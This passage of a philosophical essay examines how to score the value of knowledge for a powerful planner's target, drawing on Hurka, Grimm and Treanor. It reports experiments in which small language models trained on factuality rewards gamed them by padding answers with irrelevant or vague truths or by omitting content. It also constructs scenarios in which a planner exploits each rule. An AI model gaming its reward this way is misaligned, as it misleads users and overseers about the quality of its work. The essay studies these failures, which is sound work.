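| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, higher weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

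In this comparison, rewarding accuracy alone increased the number of true claims, but the judge rated the answers lower, apparently because more of the true claims had little to do with the question. Adding the reward for detail produced the most accurate of the six models, but the judge rated its answers lowest. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues inspected the answers and found that the model had inflated both accuracy and detail with general statements that were correct but less relevant.

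The formula may explain why the answers didn't shrink. The 1 in the denominator is there to avoid dividing by zero, but it also rewards the model for saying more, since a single true claim earns 0.5 while fifty earn 0.98.

The relevance term repaired most of the damage, although it doesn't measure truth. It was not enough when the weight on detail was ten times higher. All the judges were language models and no people checked the answers, so the last column shows what GPT-4o prefers, which is only indirect evidence of what would help a reader.

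In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) found the same drift in another small model, Qwen3-8B. When rewarded with VeriScore, the model learned to add irrelevant truths and replace details with vague, trivially true statements. The share of false claims in its long answers fell from 61.9 to 40.6 per cent, but its score on AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model compares the quality of answers, also fell, from 54.7 to 42.2. VeriScore was robust to trivial text in Jiang and colleagues' test, but a model trained to raise its score still learned to exploit the measure.

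### Saying less

A model can also raise its share of true claims by leaving out whatever it might get wrong. A model with 15 true claims and 15 false ones can score 100 per cent by keeping only the five it is surest of, if all five are true. The reader then loses ten true claims, which padding would have left in the text but made harder to find.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues fine-tuned Llama, before using reinforcement learning, on whichever of ten answers to each question had the highest share of true claims. The number of true claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5. A model can also make as many claims as before but put less information in each. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) reports that two annotators found models vaguer overall after training for factuality, and warns that the number of claims in a text doesn't show how informative they are.

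A remedy for one failure can make the other worse. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a length penalty to discourage redundant text. The penalty alone would also discourage useful detail, but the paper combines it with a reward for general quality. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) lets the user choose how much of an answer has to be correct. The researchers trained its model on examples from which they had removed the least certain details. Even at the strictest setting, only 23.6 per cent of its answers contained nothing but verified facts.

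Answers sometimes improve when a model says less. Chen, Asai and colleagues also tried an all-or-nothing reward, which is 1 if a checker finds no conflict between the answer and documents from the web, and 0 if it finds any. Padding doesn't help, because extra true claims can't make up for an error. In biographies, the number of claims per answer fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6, so the model had mostly dropped its mistakes. Its AlpacaEval score stayed close to the original, at 53.9.

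However, an answer that says almost nothing also contains no errors, and "I don't know" earns the full reward. A separate penalty for moving too far from the original model's way of answering preserved the useful detail in that model's answers. When Chen, Asai and colleagues weakened this penalty, the model gave answers too short to be of much use. A planner that removes people's uncertain beliefs to avoid losing points for error would need a similar restraint, such as a penalty for changing what people believe. But that penalty would also count against Teaching.

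### From a model's statements to people's beliefs

If a language model writes twenty times that a man plays football, FActScore may count twenty truths. Unless the target treated each rewording as a separate truth, repetition would do little for a planner, because a person who already believes something gains no new belief by hearing it again. Obvious truths are also less useful to the planner than to a model, because people already know, for example, that their neighbours breathe. The planner has to find truths people don't yet believe, and the tape measure supplies those.

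The other difference is that these experiments scored a share, whereas the counting rule scores a total. The counting rule doesn't penalize false beliefs, so the planner would gain by saying less only if the target were changed to subtract points for error or to score the share of each person's beliefs that are true. Padding can raise either kind of score, but only a share is capped, at 100 per cent, so the counting rule should reward padding more than any of these experiments did.

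Llama and Qwen drifted towards irrelevant or trivial truths without anyone showing them how, even though the designers of the scores had tried to make each claim a separate, checkable piece of information. Both models were small, and a larger one might drift less or pad more skilfully. The two rewards that worked best were based on the answer as a whole. One depended on whether it was better than the original model's answer, and the other on whether it contained any error.

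### Surprising truths that are still trivial

Core suggests a repair for the counting rule. The planner would get a point for a truth only if it is hard to predict from what everyone in the town already knows, and only one point for any two truths if one follows from the other. This would stop padding with logical variants, such as "The well is dry or the moon is made of cheese". It would also limit self-reference. A list with an 800,000th entry must have a 799,999th, so one truth about the list's length makes most of the others redundant. In the Simplified world, few truths would count, because anyone who knows the rule and where the blocks started can predict where they will go.

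Trivia passes the filter, which removes truths that people could have guessed, regardless of how much those truths explain. Suppose people read the tape to the nearest millimetre and all 3,000 possible readings are equally likely. Each reading then has a weight of about 8, more than the claim about Apollo 11 above, and no reading follows from another, so all million readings pass. Even if every truth that Teaching provides were just as surprising, Trivia would still be ahead by a factor of a thousand. Belief-fixing also passes, because the height of the church tower is no easier to guess after the builders have changed it.

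Core gives every claim it selects the same weight, however surprising the claim is. This creates the kind of threshold that Hurka rejected. Where the threshold falls depends on a list of obvious statements that someone has to write. The list for biographies includes "X is famous" and "X is a star", which aren't true of most people.

Judging relevance would handle the tape-measure problem better. Core can optionally drop irrelevant claims. *Beyond Precision* (2026) goes further by drawing up reference facts from outside sources, weighting them by relevance and salience, and measuring how well an answer covers the most important ones. A million tape-measure readings would add nothing to the score unless somebody had asked about them. But a language model usually has a question to answer, which determines much of what is relevant. Nobody in the town has asked the planner anything, so whoever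 writes its target has to decide in advance which truths matter.

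## Weighting truths by how general they are and how much they explain

W. D. Ross thought that knowledge of general principles is worth more than knowledge of "isolated matters of fact", and that a principle is worth more the more facts it can explain. He wanted our knowledge to form a system, in which we trace consequences back to their grounds and learn why things are so as well as that they are so. Hurka quotes the passage in the second of his Uehiro Lectures, which he gave at Oxford in March 2024, and bases an account of degrees of value on it. Someone writing a knowledge target could use this account to weight each truth, so that a law of motion counted for far more than a tape-measure reading.

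### Two kinds of generality

Hurka thinks Ross conflated two ideas. How many facts a principle *could* explain depends only on its content, and someone can know the principle without having explained anything with it, but a system exists only once she has done the explaining. Hurka therefore separates *intrinsic generality*, which is how many objects, times and places a truth covers, from *relative generality*, which is how many other truths the knower has used it to explain. He gave an earlier version of the account in *Perfectionism* (1993), where he called the two measures "extent" and "dominance".

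Generality and explanatory power often go together, since a truth usually has to cover a fair amount before it can explain much. But knowledge of a narrow subject can also explain a lot. On a hike north of Toronto, Hurka came across a pond with turtles that university biologists were evidently studying. They would have known how changes in the water's temperature affected each species. Similarly, a historian may see how a single battle led to many later events.

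Conversely, knowledge that covers the whole universe can have no relative generality. A schoolboy may be able to recite that every action has an equal and opposite reaction, and have good reason to trust the teacher who told him, but never have used this law to explain why a boat slides backwards when someone steps off it.

### How much of the world a truth covers

Hurka gives two reasons why it is better to know a truth that covers more. The first is that thinking about the distant past or objects light years away exercises rational powers that are impressive and distinctive of us, since other animals can think only about their immediate surroundings. The second is that knowledge matches the mind to the world, and truths that cover more of the world match the mind to more of it. Hurka thinks Ross got most of these ideas from F. H. Bradley, who asked how much of his world an item of knowledge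 contained. Even a narrow fact may have some of this value if it is remote enough, such as a fact about an event in ancient Rome or the chemistry of a distant star.

The value of a truth can't rise in proportion to its coverage, though. If it did, and a tape-measure reading covered one event while a law of motion covered $10^{20}$, the law would be worth $10^{20}$ readings. Nobody could take enough readings to match that, which seems to help the target, but nobody could match it by learning anything else either. A woman who knew her country's whole history in detail would gain almost nothing compared with someone who had learned the law. Hurka doesn't find such gaps credible. He concludes that each addition to a truth's coverage must add less value than the one before, and that the value must have an upper bound. He also suggests that it may be better to know about the things a truth covers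 as individuals than to know the truth only as an abstract generalisation, which would further limit what a law is worth.

He gives no formula, but this one has the right shape:

$$g(x)=\frac{100\,x}{x+9{,}999}$$

Here $x$ is the number of things a truth covers and $g(x)$ is its weight, which is always below 100. A truth about one thing weighs 0.01, one about 101 things weighs 1, and one about a million things weighs 99.

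The bound limits the weight of a single truth but not the total weight of many, so a planner can raise the total by splitting one truth into several. A truth about how a million stones fall weighs 99. If the planner teaches it as 10,000 separate truths about a hundred stones each, one for every garden and stretch of river bank, the total is about 9,900. Splitting raises the total under any measure that starts at zero and rises more and more slowly as a truth covers more things, because the first few things covered always add the most.

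Kraut doubts that a truth's coverage matters. He imagines lawns scattered across the cosmos, and thinks that a count of all their grass would be no better to have than a count of the grass outside your house. It is hard to disagree, and some truths are even broader and less interesting. For example, "Nothing anywhere is both a spoon and a trout" covers every spoon and every trout there will ever be. With a list of 1,415 nouns for things that don't overlap, a planner could produce just over a million such truths, and weighting by coverage would give most of them about the same weight as a law of nature. People may be said to know some of these already, but nobody has thought about most of them, so the planner can still have people form the beliefs one by one.

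Hurka is unsure how to specify intrinsic generality and how much weight to give it. In *Event Summary*, a write-up of the lectures, Moore (2024) reports Hurka's suggestion that relative generality may contribute more. The example of the spoons and trout is a good reason to agree, since hardly anyone could use such a truth to explain anything.

### Whether enough trivia can outweigh a law

The upper bound also means that enough trivial truths can outweigh even the greatest law. If a reading weighs 0.01 and the greatest law weighs 100, then 10,001 readings weigh 100.01, which is more than the law. Under Trivia, someone can take that many readings in three and a half days.

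This problem faces anyone who gives every truth some value and adds the values up. The obvious way to avoid it is a threshold, below which truths are worth nothing. According to Hurka, the philosopher Gwen Bradford, whose book *Achievement* is about the value of difficult accomplishments, takes roughly this line about achievements. Hurka rejects thresholds because of how they treat truths close to the cutoff. With a threshold at a weight of 1, a single truth that weighs 1.01 is worth more than a billion truths that weigh 0.99 each, since those are worth nothing. He says that readers who prefer a threshold can add one to his account.

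Setting a threshold and adding everything up both have consequences that seem wrong, and it isn't obvious which is worse as a claim about value. For someone writing a target, though, a threshold seems safer. Its problems arise among borderline truths, where a planner that gets the ranking slightly wrong does little damage. If every truth counts, a planner may take people out of school and have them collect trivial measurements instead. So one could agree with Hurka that trivial truths have a little value and still leave them out of the target.

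One could also make the cutoff less abrupt by subtracting the threshold from each weight. With a threshold of 1, a truth that weighs 1.01 then counts for 0.01, and a truth that weighs 3 counts for 2. The billion truths below the threshold still count for less than the one just above it, but only by 0.01. Hurka doesn't discuss this version, and his objection seems much weaker against it.

A planner can lift trivia over either kind of threshold by bundling it. If the threshold is 0.1, a single reading weighs 0.01 and earns nothing, but a truth that reports eleven readings covers eleven events and weighs 0.11. So the planner has people learn their readings in short tables, each covering just under two minutes of work. A million readings make 90,909 such tables, which earn 9,990 points, almost as much as the 10,000 that the readings would have earned without a threshold. The gentler threshold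 requires larger tables, and tables of a hundred readings earn about 8,900 points in total. To prevent this, whoever writes the target would have to say whether a table is one truth or many, and Treanor's work on counting beliefs suggests that there may be no fact of the matter.

### How much a truth explains

The case for relative generality is similar. Connecting truths so that some explain others also takes rational powers that Hurka thinks other animals lack. And if explanatory connections are part of reality, matching your mind to them is important too. In his view, connecting truths this way produces understanding, which he treats as an especially good kind of knowledge, though some philosophers regard it as a separate good.

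He illustrates the measure with diagrams in which lines run down from each truth to the truths it explains. Every known truth gets one unit of value for itself and one more for every other truth that the person has used it to explain, including those it explains through an intermediate step. If $K$ is the set of truths she knows and $e(p)$ is the number she has used $p$ to explain, the total is

$$R=\sum_{p\in K}\bigl(1+e(p)\bigr)$$

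The first three rows below are Hurka's own examples. The last applies his arithmetic to an arrangement that he doesn't draw.

| How seven known truths are connected | Units |
| --- | --- |
| No connections | 7 |
| One truth explains the other six | 13 |
| One truth explains two, and each of those explains two more | 17 |
| Each truth explains the next, in a single chain | 28 |

In the third arrangement, the four truths at the bottom get one unit each, the two in the middle get three each, and the one at the top gets seven. Hurka calls this the most simple-minded way to assign the units and doesn't defend the numbers. But he wants a body of knowledge to be worth more than its parts would be separately, and more integrated knowledge to be worth more still.

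He suggests two refinements. It should count for more to explain truths of different kinds than to explain many similar ones. Newton's theory was so illuminating because it gave one explanation for the motion of bodies on Earth and the motion of planets round the sun, which people had thought were separate subjects. And knowledge should count for more when it is precise. It is better to know that falling objects accelerate at 9.8 metres per second squared than to know that the figure is somewhere between 8 and 12. (A planner that got credit for precision would probably buy finer tape measures.)

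Hurka also considers the case where the belief at the top of the 17-unit arrangement is false. If the person had no good evidence for it, it contributes nothing, but the six truths below it keep their ten units. If she had good evidence both for the belief and for its explaining the others, he gives it half of its usual seven units. This fits the first lecture, where Hurka (2024) says that justified belief has some value even when false, and describes a scientist who examines the evidence carefully and arrives at a theory that fits it but is wrong.

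The half credit seems fair to the scientist, but a powerful planner could abuse it by forging excellent evidence for one grand theory, such as that the town's founders secretly planned everything that has happened there since. Each person who used the theory to "explain" a million facts they already knew would gain about half a million units for believing something false. A target that scores only knowledge avoids this, but it also gives the honest scientist nothing for her theory.

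A school board that used a weighting like this would probably do good. In the third lecture, Hurka (2024) uses it to defend much of the ordinary curriculum. Pupils should learn some physics and how natural selection produced today's species, partly because understanding such things is good in itself. Geography gives them a map of the whole world and helps them explain their own part of it, such as why a city downwind of mountains gets little rain. Someone who knows how the same causes have worked elsewhere is also less likely to give her own government all the credit or blame for local events. These are better reasons for teaching geography than the number of facts pupils learn from it.

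### Manufacturing something to explain

None of these philosophers has a powerful planner in mind, so the cases in this part are invented and judged by Hurka's measures.

The easiest way to abuse these weightings is to teach laws as slogans. Under intrinsic generality, a schoolboy gets full credit for reciting Newton's third law. Under relative generality, he gets credit only for what he has explained with it, so the planner has him memorize explanations too, such as that the boat slid back or the gun recoiled because of the law, with a card for each. A teacher would discover that he had only memorized them by asking about a case that wasn't on the cards, but neither weighting requires such a test.

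A more ambitious planner could give people real explanations of things that aren't worth explaining. Suppose it stamps a number on each of a million objects in the town, using a rule it made up. People learn the rule and can then work out why the spoon in the third drawer is number 4,017. On Hurka's simple arithmetic, knowing the labels is worth a million units and knowing the rule is worth 1,000,001. If the planner adds a rule for each of a thousand streets, derived from the main rule, the total rises from 2,000,001 to 3,002,001. Each further layer of rules adds about another million.

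The rule does explain the labels. The spoon is number 4,017 because the planner followed the rule, just as a book has a certain number on its spine because a librarian followed a classification scheme. Both of Hurka's grounds also apply. Working out a label from a chain of rules is an exercise of reason that a turtle isn't capable of, and the connection between the rule and the labels is part of reality because the planner created it. The Simplified world is similar, since a single rule explains where each block is and where it will go next.

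A list that refers to itself scores even higher. The man writes down that he has made a seventh entry, and this note becomes the eighth. He wrote the eighth because he noticed the seventh, so each entry helps to explain the next one and, through it, all the later ones. A million truths in a single chain are worth 500,000,500,000 units. He couldn't think through each of those connections separately, so perhaps he should get credit only for seeing how each entry led to the next, but he would still have 1,999,999 units. On this account, the historian's battle is valuable because it led to a long chain of effects, and the first entry has had far more effects within the list than most battles have had within a history book.

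Capping the value any one truth gets for explaining others doesn't solve this. With a cap of 100 units per truth, the list is still worth about 100 million units.

Kraut objects to Hurka's account of achievement. He thinks carrying out a complicated plan for a trivial goal has no value if it uses no mental or physical capacity that we recognise as valuable. Someone could say the same about mastering a complicated system of labels. But a target based on this idea needs a list of valuable capacities, and that list would surely include memory and deduction, which people would use to learn the labels.

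Hurka's preference for varied explanations offers a different approach. Suppose a person gets one unit for each topic in which she knows something and another for each topic in which she can explain something. If Teaching covers 100 topics and includes some explanation in each, it is worth 200. The whole list counts as one topic and is worth 2, and so do the labels. This ranking is sensible, but it relies on someone having sorted truths into topics, which has the same difficulties as counting truths by topic. If the planner labels trout and gravestones as well as spoons, do people now have an explanation that unites three subjects? Newton found something that stones and planets already had in common, whereas the planner created what trout and gravestones have in common by stamping them.

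That suggests giving no credit for explaining anything the planner itself brought about. This rule would exclude the labels and the white plain, but it would also exclude knowing why the planner's new bridge stays up, which is worth learning. It might not exclude the list, since the man, not the planner, writes the entries.

### Scoring three of the policies again

To compare the measures, suppose that Teaching covers 100 topics with ten truths in each, and that one truth in each topic is a principle that explains the other nine. Each principle has a weight of 100, close to the maximum under the formula above, and each of the other taught truths has a weight of 1. A tape-measure reading or a truth about one's own beliefs has a weight of 0.01. The scores are per person.

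| Policy | Weights for coverage, added up | Same weights, with a threshold of 0.1 | Hurka's explanatory units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teaching | 10,900 | 10,900 | 1,900 |
| Trivia | 10,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Self-reference | 10,000 | 0 | 500,000,500,000 |

Teaching leads in the first column, which it never did under the counting rule. But it leads Trivia by only 900 points, and people can make that up with another 90,001 readings, which take about a month. The lead reflects how long the policies run more than which is better for people.

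The second column looks much more secure only if the planner doesn't bundle readings. Combining them into tables of eleven brings Trivia back up to 9,990, and two more months of measuring would put it well ahead. The planner could also switch from readings to truths about spoons and trout, which have so much weight that any threshold excluding them would also exclude the laws of physics.

The third column is the most surprising, because teaching was supposed to have the advantage over tape measures in explanation. The readings explain nothing, but Trivia still wins because each reading gets a full unit just for being known. Even if all 1,000 taught truths formed a single chain, the most valuable arrangement possible under this arithmetic, they would score only 500,500 units, about half of Trivia's total. Hurka didn't mean each trivial truth to have as much basic value as any other truth,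 so it would be fairer to lower the unit for a reading to 0.01. Trivia's score then falls to 10,000, which is still more than the 1,900 units for Teaching as described. Teaching would win only if the basic value of a reading were below 0.0019, and even then the planner could restore Trivia's lead by running it for longer.

Lowering the basic value does not fix Self-reference, because nearly all of its score comes from explanation. Adopting relative generality to block the tape-measure case therefore makes listing one's own beliefs by far the most efficient way to raise the score, unless the target also discounts truths of the same kind.

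### Physics and the people close to us

Even with the tricks ruled out, the weights could change how people live in ways they might regret. Suppose a father has ten spare hours, which he can spend learning a law of physics or being with his daughter and learning twenty things about her. If the law has a weight of 100 and each fact about his daughter has a weight of 1, he gains 100 points by studying physics and 20 by spending the time with her. The planner can steer him toward physics without forcing him, by closing the playground and opening a lecture hall.

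Hurka assumes that a state will promote knowledge among adults only by non-coercive means. He imagines a state that makes adults sit exams in general knowledge and imprisons those who do badly, and gives several reasons against it. People may have a right to choose their own course of life. Coercion would also destroy the good of seeking knowledge for its own sake, because people would be studying to stay out of prison. The planner would ignore these reasons, along with whatever else the father and daughter would miss.

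The father's knowledge scores much higher on relative generality. Hurka stresses that both measures are *formal*: they depend on how much a truth covers and how it relates to other truths, not on whether its subject is good or important. He thinks understanding pleasure is no better in itself than understanding pain. Physics scores higher than geology on wide coverage, but someone can have highly integrated knowledge of car engines, 1960s popular music or a friend's personality. Suppose the father learns that his daughter once got lost in a crowd, and this explains the other nineteen things he has found out. On the simple arithmetic he gains 39 units, compared with 19 for a topic in which one principle explains nine other truths.

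Kraut worries that Hurka's scheme, as set out in *The Best Things in Life*, makes theoretical physicists' lives better than historians'. A biographer of Hitler knows about one small part of the world over a short time, and she may insist on explaining events in Nazi Germany by how unique accidents came together, not by general laws. Kraut seems right that her knowledge would score lower for coverage. It is less clear that it would score lower for explanation, at least on the arithmetic in the later lectures. If six accidents each help to explain one event, each accident gets two units and the event gets one, for a total of 13. Seven truths get the same total when one of them explains the other six. So the historian needn't score lower for explanation, provided that a partial explanation counts as much as a full one.

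Who has the knowledge also matters. Thomas Nagel argued that we care about the highest level anyone reaches in goods like these, and much less about how many people reach it. For example, it matters that somebody has proved Fermat's Last Theorem, but much less whether others can prove it too. Hurka accepts this as a possible addition, because it gives a reason to fund research that few people will ever follow, but he thinks the main concern should be that everyone leads a good life. Moore notes that, on this view, a large amount of less general knowledge spread across a population may be better than more significant knowledge held by a privileged few.

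But adding up everyone's units doesn't guarantee that the planner will spread knowledge around. In a chain, the units grow roughly with the square of the number of truths. If each of the 100 people in the town has a chain of 1,000 truths, they have about 50 million units between them. One person with a chain of 100,000 truths has about 5 billion. If the planner could find such a chain and a person able to hold it, it would do best to educate her and neglect the other 99.

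Hurka tentatively suggests a change that would help the father. Knowing about yourself may have special value, and by extension so may knowing about beings related to you, such as members of your species, nation or community. He uses this to explain why history and geography might make up for covering less than physics, and he admits that it departs a little from purely formal measures. The special value could apply even more strongly to knowledge of a daughter than to knowledge of a nation. But Hurka doesn't say how large it is. With the coverage weights above, the father's knowledge of his daughter would have to count for more than five times its normal weight for the planner to leave the playground open.

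## Weighting truths by human interest or by how much truth they contain

A father who has to choose between learning about physics and learning about his daughter could probably say at once which he would prefer. His preference doesn't affect Hurka's measures, which depend only on how much a truth covers and explains. A welfare target could instead give more weight to truths that people want to know.

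Several philosophers have restricted the aim of inquiry in this way. William Alston thought we want true beliefs "about matters that are of interest or importance to us", a phrase that Treanor quotes along with a similar one from Susan Haack. Alvin Goldman saw trivial truths as a reason to revise the claim that all true beliefs are valuable. As *Why can’t what is true be valuable?* reports, he limited the core value to "truth-possession on topics of interest". As a scoring rule, this becomes

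$$S_c=\sum_{i}\sum_{p} c(i,p)\,K(i,p)$$

Here $K(i,p)$ means the same as in the counting rule, and $c(i,p)$ is how curious person $i$ is about the matter, from 0 to 1. Suppose people's curiosity averages 0.5 for what they learn under Teaching and is zero for tape-measure readings. Teaching then scores 500 per person and Trivia scores nothing. If the father's curiosity is 1 for each of the twenty facts about his daughter and 0.5 for the law of physics, he gains 20 points by spending time with her and half a point by attending the lecture. The rule also gives the planner information it lacked when it tried to judge relevance, because people's curiosity indicates which questions they have.

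### Why so many truths leave us indifferent

Grimm compares curiosity to thirst. Drinking when thirsty seems good in itself, apart from what the water does for your body, and so does finding out something you are curious about. But curiosity, unlike thirst, can seem to have no limits, which makes it tempting to agree with Kvanvig and Lynch that every truth is worth knowing.

Grimm thinks this misdescribes curiosity. Suppose you sit down in a library and see a sheet of paper face down on the desk. You will probably turn it over. If you only wanted one more truth, you could just as well have counted the specks of dust on the desk. You probably hope to return the paper to its owner or, more likely in Grimm's view, to find out somebody else's business.

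Grimm compares wanting truth with wanting to read. Someone can want to read *Don Quixote* for its own sake, because it is funny and poignant, without thinking that reading just anything is worthwhile. Grimm thinks reading the fine print in a Sears catalogue has no value of this kind, not even a little that other things outweigh. Similarly, we can want a truth for its own sake because of what it is about. If Grimm is right, someone who values truth for its own sake needn't give each tape-measure reading even a tiny value, so many readings needn't add up to an absurd total.

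To explain which subjects interest us and why, Philip Kitcher says that we care about the questions that matter to us. Grimm finds this too vague and suggests that at least two kinds of question naturally arouse curiosity. We wonder what other people are doing, for example when a stranger in a coffee shop takes out a book. We also wonder why things are one way rather than another, such as why the tide is sometimes high and sometimes low.

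Grimm thinks that wondering why is the only purely intellectual kind of curiosity. It comes from being puzzled that things could have been otherwise. Our interest in what other people are doing has practical roots, even when we have no use for the answer. Many philosophers eagerly follow news about which professors are changing jobs, but Grimm suspects they would soon lose interest in the same kind of news from Alpha Centauri.

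He also raises a problem for Alston and Goldman. Both judge beliefs by how well they serve the goal of believing interesting or important truths. But if a bored patient carelessly counts the specks of dust on a doctor's coffee table, his belief about the total is unjustified, even though the total doesn't matter. So the standards for a good belief can't depend on whether the subject is interesting. The formula above avoids this problem by applying the same standard of knowledge to every truth and using interest only to set each truth's weight.

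### Making people curious about cheap truths

Grimm mentions that we might become interested in phone numbers if we got a job as a typesetter for the phone-book company. Curiosity therefore depends on circumstances, which the planner controls. The planner could make people more curious about tape-measure readings by starting a league with teams, prizes and a newspaper that prints the week's readings. Once their curiosity about a reading reaches 0.0005, a thousandth of their curiosity about what they learn under Teaching, a million readings are worth 500 points and Trivia ties with Teaching. If the planner could alter minds directly, it might make every reading fascinating, and Trivia would then score 1,000,000, as it does under the counting rule.

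A planner could meet this target by getting people interested in truths that are easy to learn, just as it could satisfy desires by cultivating a desire that grass be green. The same repair is possible here, which is to count only the interests people had before the planner started. But good teaching creates curiosity as well as satisfying it. If a girl had never heard of chemistry when the planner started, the target would not count any of the chemistry she later learned, even if she came to love it.

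Fixing people's interests in advance also leaves the planner with an easy supply of truths that people already care about. Everyone in the town has 99 neighbours. If each neighbour does something new every minute of a sixteen-hour day, they generate 95,040 new facts a day. At the pace set for Trivia, a person can take in only 2,880 facts a day, so the supply won't run out. If people's curiosity about each fact is only 0.01, a million of them are worth 10,000 points, twenty times as much as Teaching. The planner could therefore score higher by putting cameras in people's kitchens than by choosing Teaching, without manipulating anyone's curiosity.

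Grimm's distinction might exclude this, because he thinks our interest in other people is mostly practical. But he allows that their behaviour can also puzzle us, and then we want to know why someone did one thing rather than another. Alston pointed out that we can ask for an explanation of any fact. So even a target that counted only answers to "why" questions could include why a certain spoon bears the number 4,017 rather than 4,018.

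### What deserves curiosity

Perhaps the weights should depend on which truths deserve people's curiosity rather than which ones people are curious about. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Value* similarly distinguishes subjective value, which depends on what people desire or plan, from objective value, which doesn't. *Why can’t what is true be valuable?* describes a hypothetical property of "objective interestingness" that many truths have, though most don't, regardless of anyone's state of mind. If the weights depended on this property, starting a tape-measure league wouldn't change them.

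Such weights would also be fairer to people who are less curious than they might be. Grimm notes that someone could watch the tides all her life and never wonder about them because work, illness or depression left her no energy. Weights based on her actual interests would count an explanation of the tides as worth nothing to her.

However, objective interestingness is only one example of what could make some truths more valuable than others, and there is no account of which truths have it. The writer of the target would have to supply one, and "deserves curiosity" is no more definite than Hooker's "important". A compromise would be to count what people would want to know if they had plenty of time and information and nobody had manipulated them. Someone other than the planner should estimate this, because the planner would gain by concluding that people would want truths that are easy to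 supply, such as measurements.

### Whether a trivial truth contains less truth

In *Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry*, Treanor answers the problem of trivial truths without relying on human interests. He imagines a choice between two doors. One hides the distance in millimetres between two grains of sand, and the other hides the truth that stars form when massive clouds of molecular hydrogen collapse under gravity. An inquirer would choose the second door. Since each door offers one truth, critics conclude that she must want something besides truth, such as importance.

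Now suppose one door hides the truth that Affan has a daughter, and the other hides the truth that he has a daughter and a son. The inquirer would prefer to learn about both children because she would get more truth, so nobody would conclude from her preference that she wants something besides truth.

A critic might object that the sentence about both children combines two truths. Treanor replies that the sentence about stars also combines several, though without using "and": that stars form, that they form from clouds of molecular hydrogen, and that those clouds have collapsed. Even "Affan has a daughter" combines the truths that he has a child and that the child is female. Bertrand Russell made a similar remark about "Socrates is dead", which means that Socrates was alive and no longer is. So the critics need two truths that contain the same amount of truth, one of which is still better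 to know. Treanor thinks they have given no reason to believe that their examples meet this condition.

In *The Measure of Knowledge*, Treanor compares inquiry to gold mining. Miners prefer nuggets to dust, but only because a nugget contains more gold.

This answers the critics' argument, but it isn't enough for a target. Treanor grants that truth may still not be the only thing worth having from an intellectual point of view. Nobody has a way to measure an amount of truth as a miner weighs a nugget of gold. Enough gold dust also weighs as much as any nugget, so if a tape-measure reading is like a speck of that dust, enough readings will again outweigh an education.

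In *Truth and Epistemic Value*, Treanor doubts that we can measure truth by breaking sentences down into basic truths and counting those. The paper compares the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* with a tourist pamphlet about Dirleton Castle, a ruin in Scotland. The encyclopaedia obviously contains more truth, but not because it has more sentences, since sentences vary in size. Counting basic truths instead would require analysis to reach the simplest facts, as Russell and other early twentieth-century philosophers hoped it would. But although the pamphlet says that the castle is built of sandstone, it doesn't say, even implicitly, everything that it takes to be sandstone, so the sentence doesn't contain a complete list of basic truths to count.

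Treanor also considers measuring truth by what it enables people to do. Someone who had read the pamphlet could find her way from the castle's pantry to its kitchen, and someone who had learned the whole encyclopaedia could do far more. But abilities are no easier to count than truths, because it is hard to say where one ability ends and the next begins.

### The most distant world you haven't ruled out

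*The Measure of Knowledge* explores a measure that doesn't involve counting. A *possible world* is a complete way that things could have been, down to the last grain of sand. Everything you know rules out some possible worlds. Of those that remain, some are only slightly different from the actual world and others are very different, or "distant". We could measure your ignorance by the most distant world that you haven't ruled out:

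$$D(i)=\max_{w\in W_i} d(w,@)$$

Here $W_i$ is the set of worlds compatible with everything person $i$ knows, $@$ is the actual world, and $d$ is the distance between two worlds. The lower $D(i)$ is, the more she knows.

Suppose two people know the same things, and then one learns that Treanor's shirt has an even number of threads while the other learns that there are electrons. Learning about electrons brings a person's most distant remaining world much closer than learning about the threads does, because a world without electrons would be enormously different from ours. The measure therefore gives more weight to the more significant truth, whether or not anyone is interested in it.

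Treanor offers this measure only as an illustration and rejects it. Necessary truths, such as those of mathematics, hold in every possible world, so learning them rules out none of those worlds. A planner could teach the whole town geometry without improving the score. People also add nothing to the score by learning what follows from something they already know, because they have already ruled out every world where it is false. If the facts about the smallest particles determine all the others, someone who knew them all would not raise their score by studying chemistry, biology or geology.

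Denying credit for logical consequences stops people from raising their scores with truths like "The well is dry or the moon is made of cheese". But it also means that a student gets no credit for working out something important from what she already knows.

Treanor's more basic objection is that nobody has a good account of distance between worlds. Philosophers usually explain it as overall similarity, with some respects of similarity counting more than others. A measure of distance therefore requires a measure of similarity.

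### Resemblance between mind and world

For this reason Treanor measures knowledge directly by how closely the world as you represent it resembles the actual world. Unlike a possible world, your picture of the world can be incomplete. His example is a painting of Genghis Khan, which doesn't settle when Genghis Khan was born or whether he ever tasted spearmint. We can still ask how much Genghis Khan resembles the man in the painting. Because the comparison doesn't involve complete worlds, Treanor thinks it can give credit for knowing necessary truths and consequences of what we already know. But he doesn't explain how learning a theorem would make someone's picture of the world more like the actual world.

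Treanor (2019), in *Perspectivalism About Knowledge and Error*, applies the idea to a pair much like Smith and Jones. Charlie knows that Edinburgh is the capital of Scotland and began as a medieval town around a castle, so anything he couldn't tell apart from Edinburgh would have to be a lot like it. Zachary knows just as many truths about Edinburgh, such as that it isn't the number 5, but for all he knows it could be the Andromeda Galaxy.

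Scoring knowledge by similarity would prevent several kinds of padding. "Nothing anywhere is both a spoon and a trout" counted almost as much as a law of nature when the weights depended on coverage, but it would add little to a similarity score because people learn very little about spoons from it. Splitting a description of the old stone tower into five sentences wouldn't raise the score either, because people would have the same picture of the tower.

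### Which resemblances count

We still need to know what makes one thing more similar to another. Treanor imagines two artificial-intelligence devices that each copy an apple. One makes a copy that scientists would have trouble telling from the original. The other makes something of roughly the right size and shape, but with pebbly skin and the density of foam. The first copy is more like the apple because of which properties they share, not how many. Nelson Goodman argued that any two things share exactly as many properties as any other two. Having grown on a McIntosh tree contributes far more to two apples' similarity than being smaller than a billion cubic light years does.

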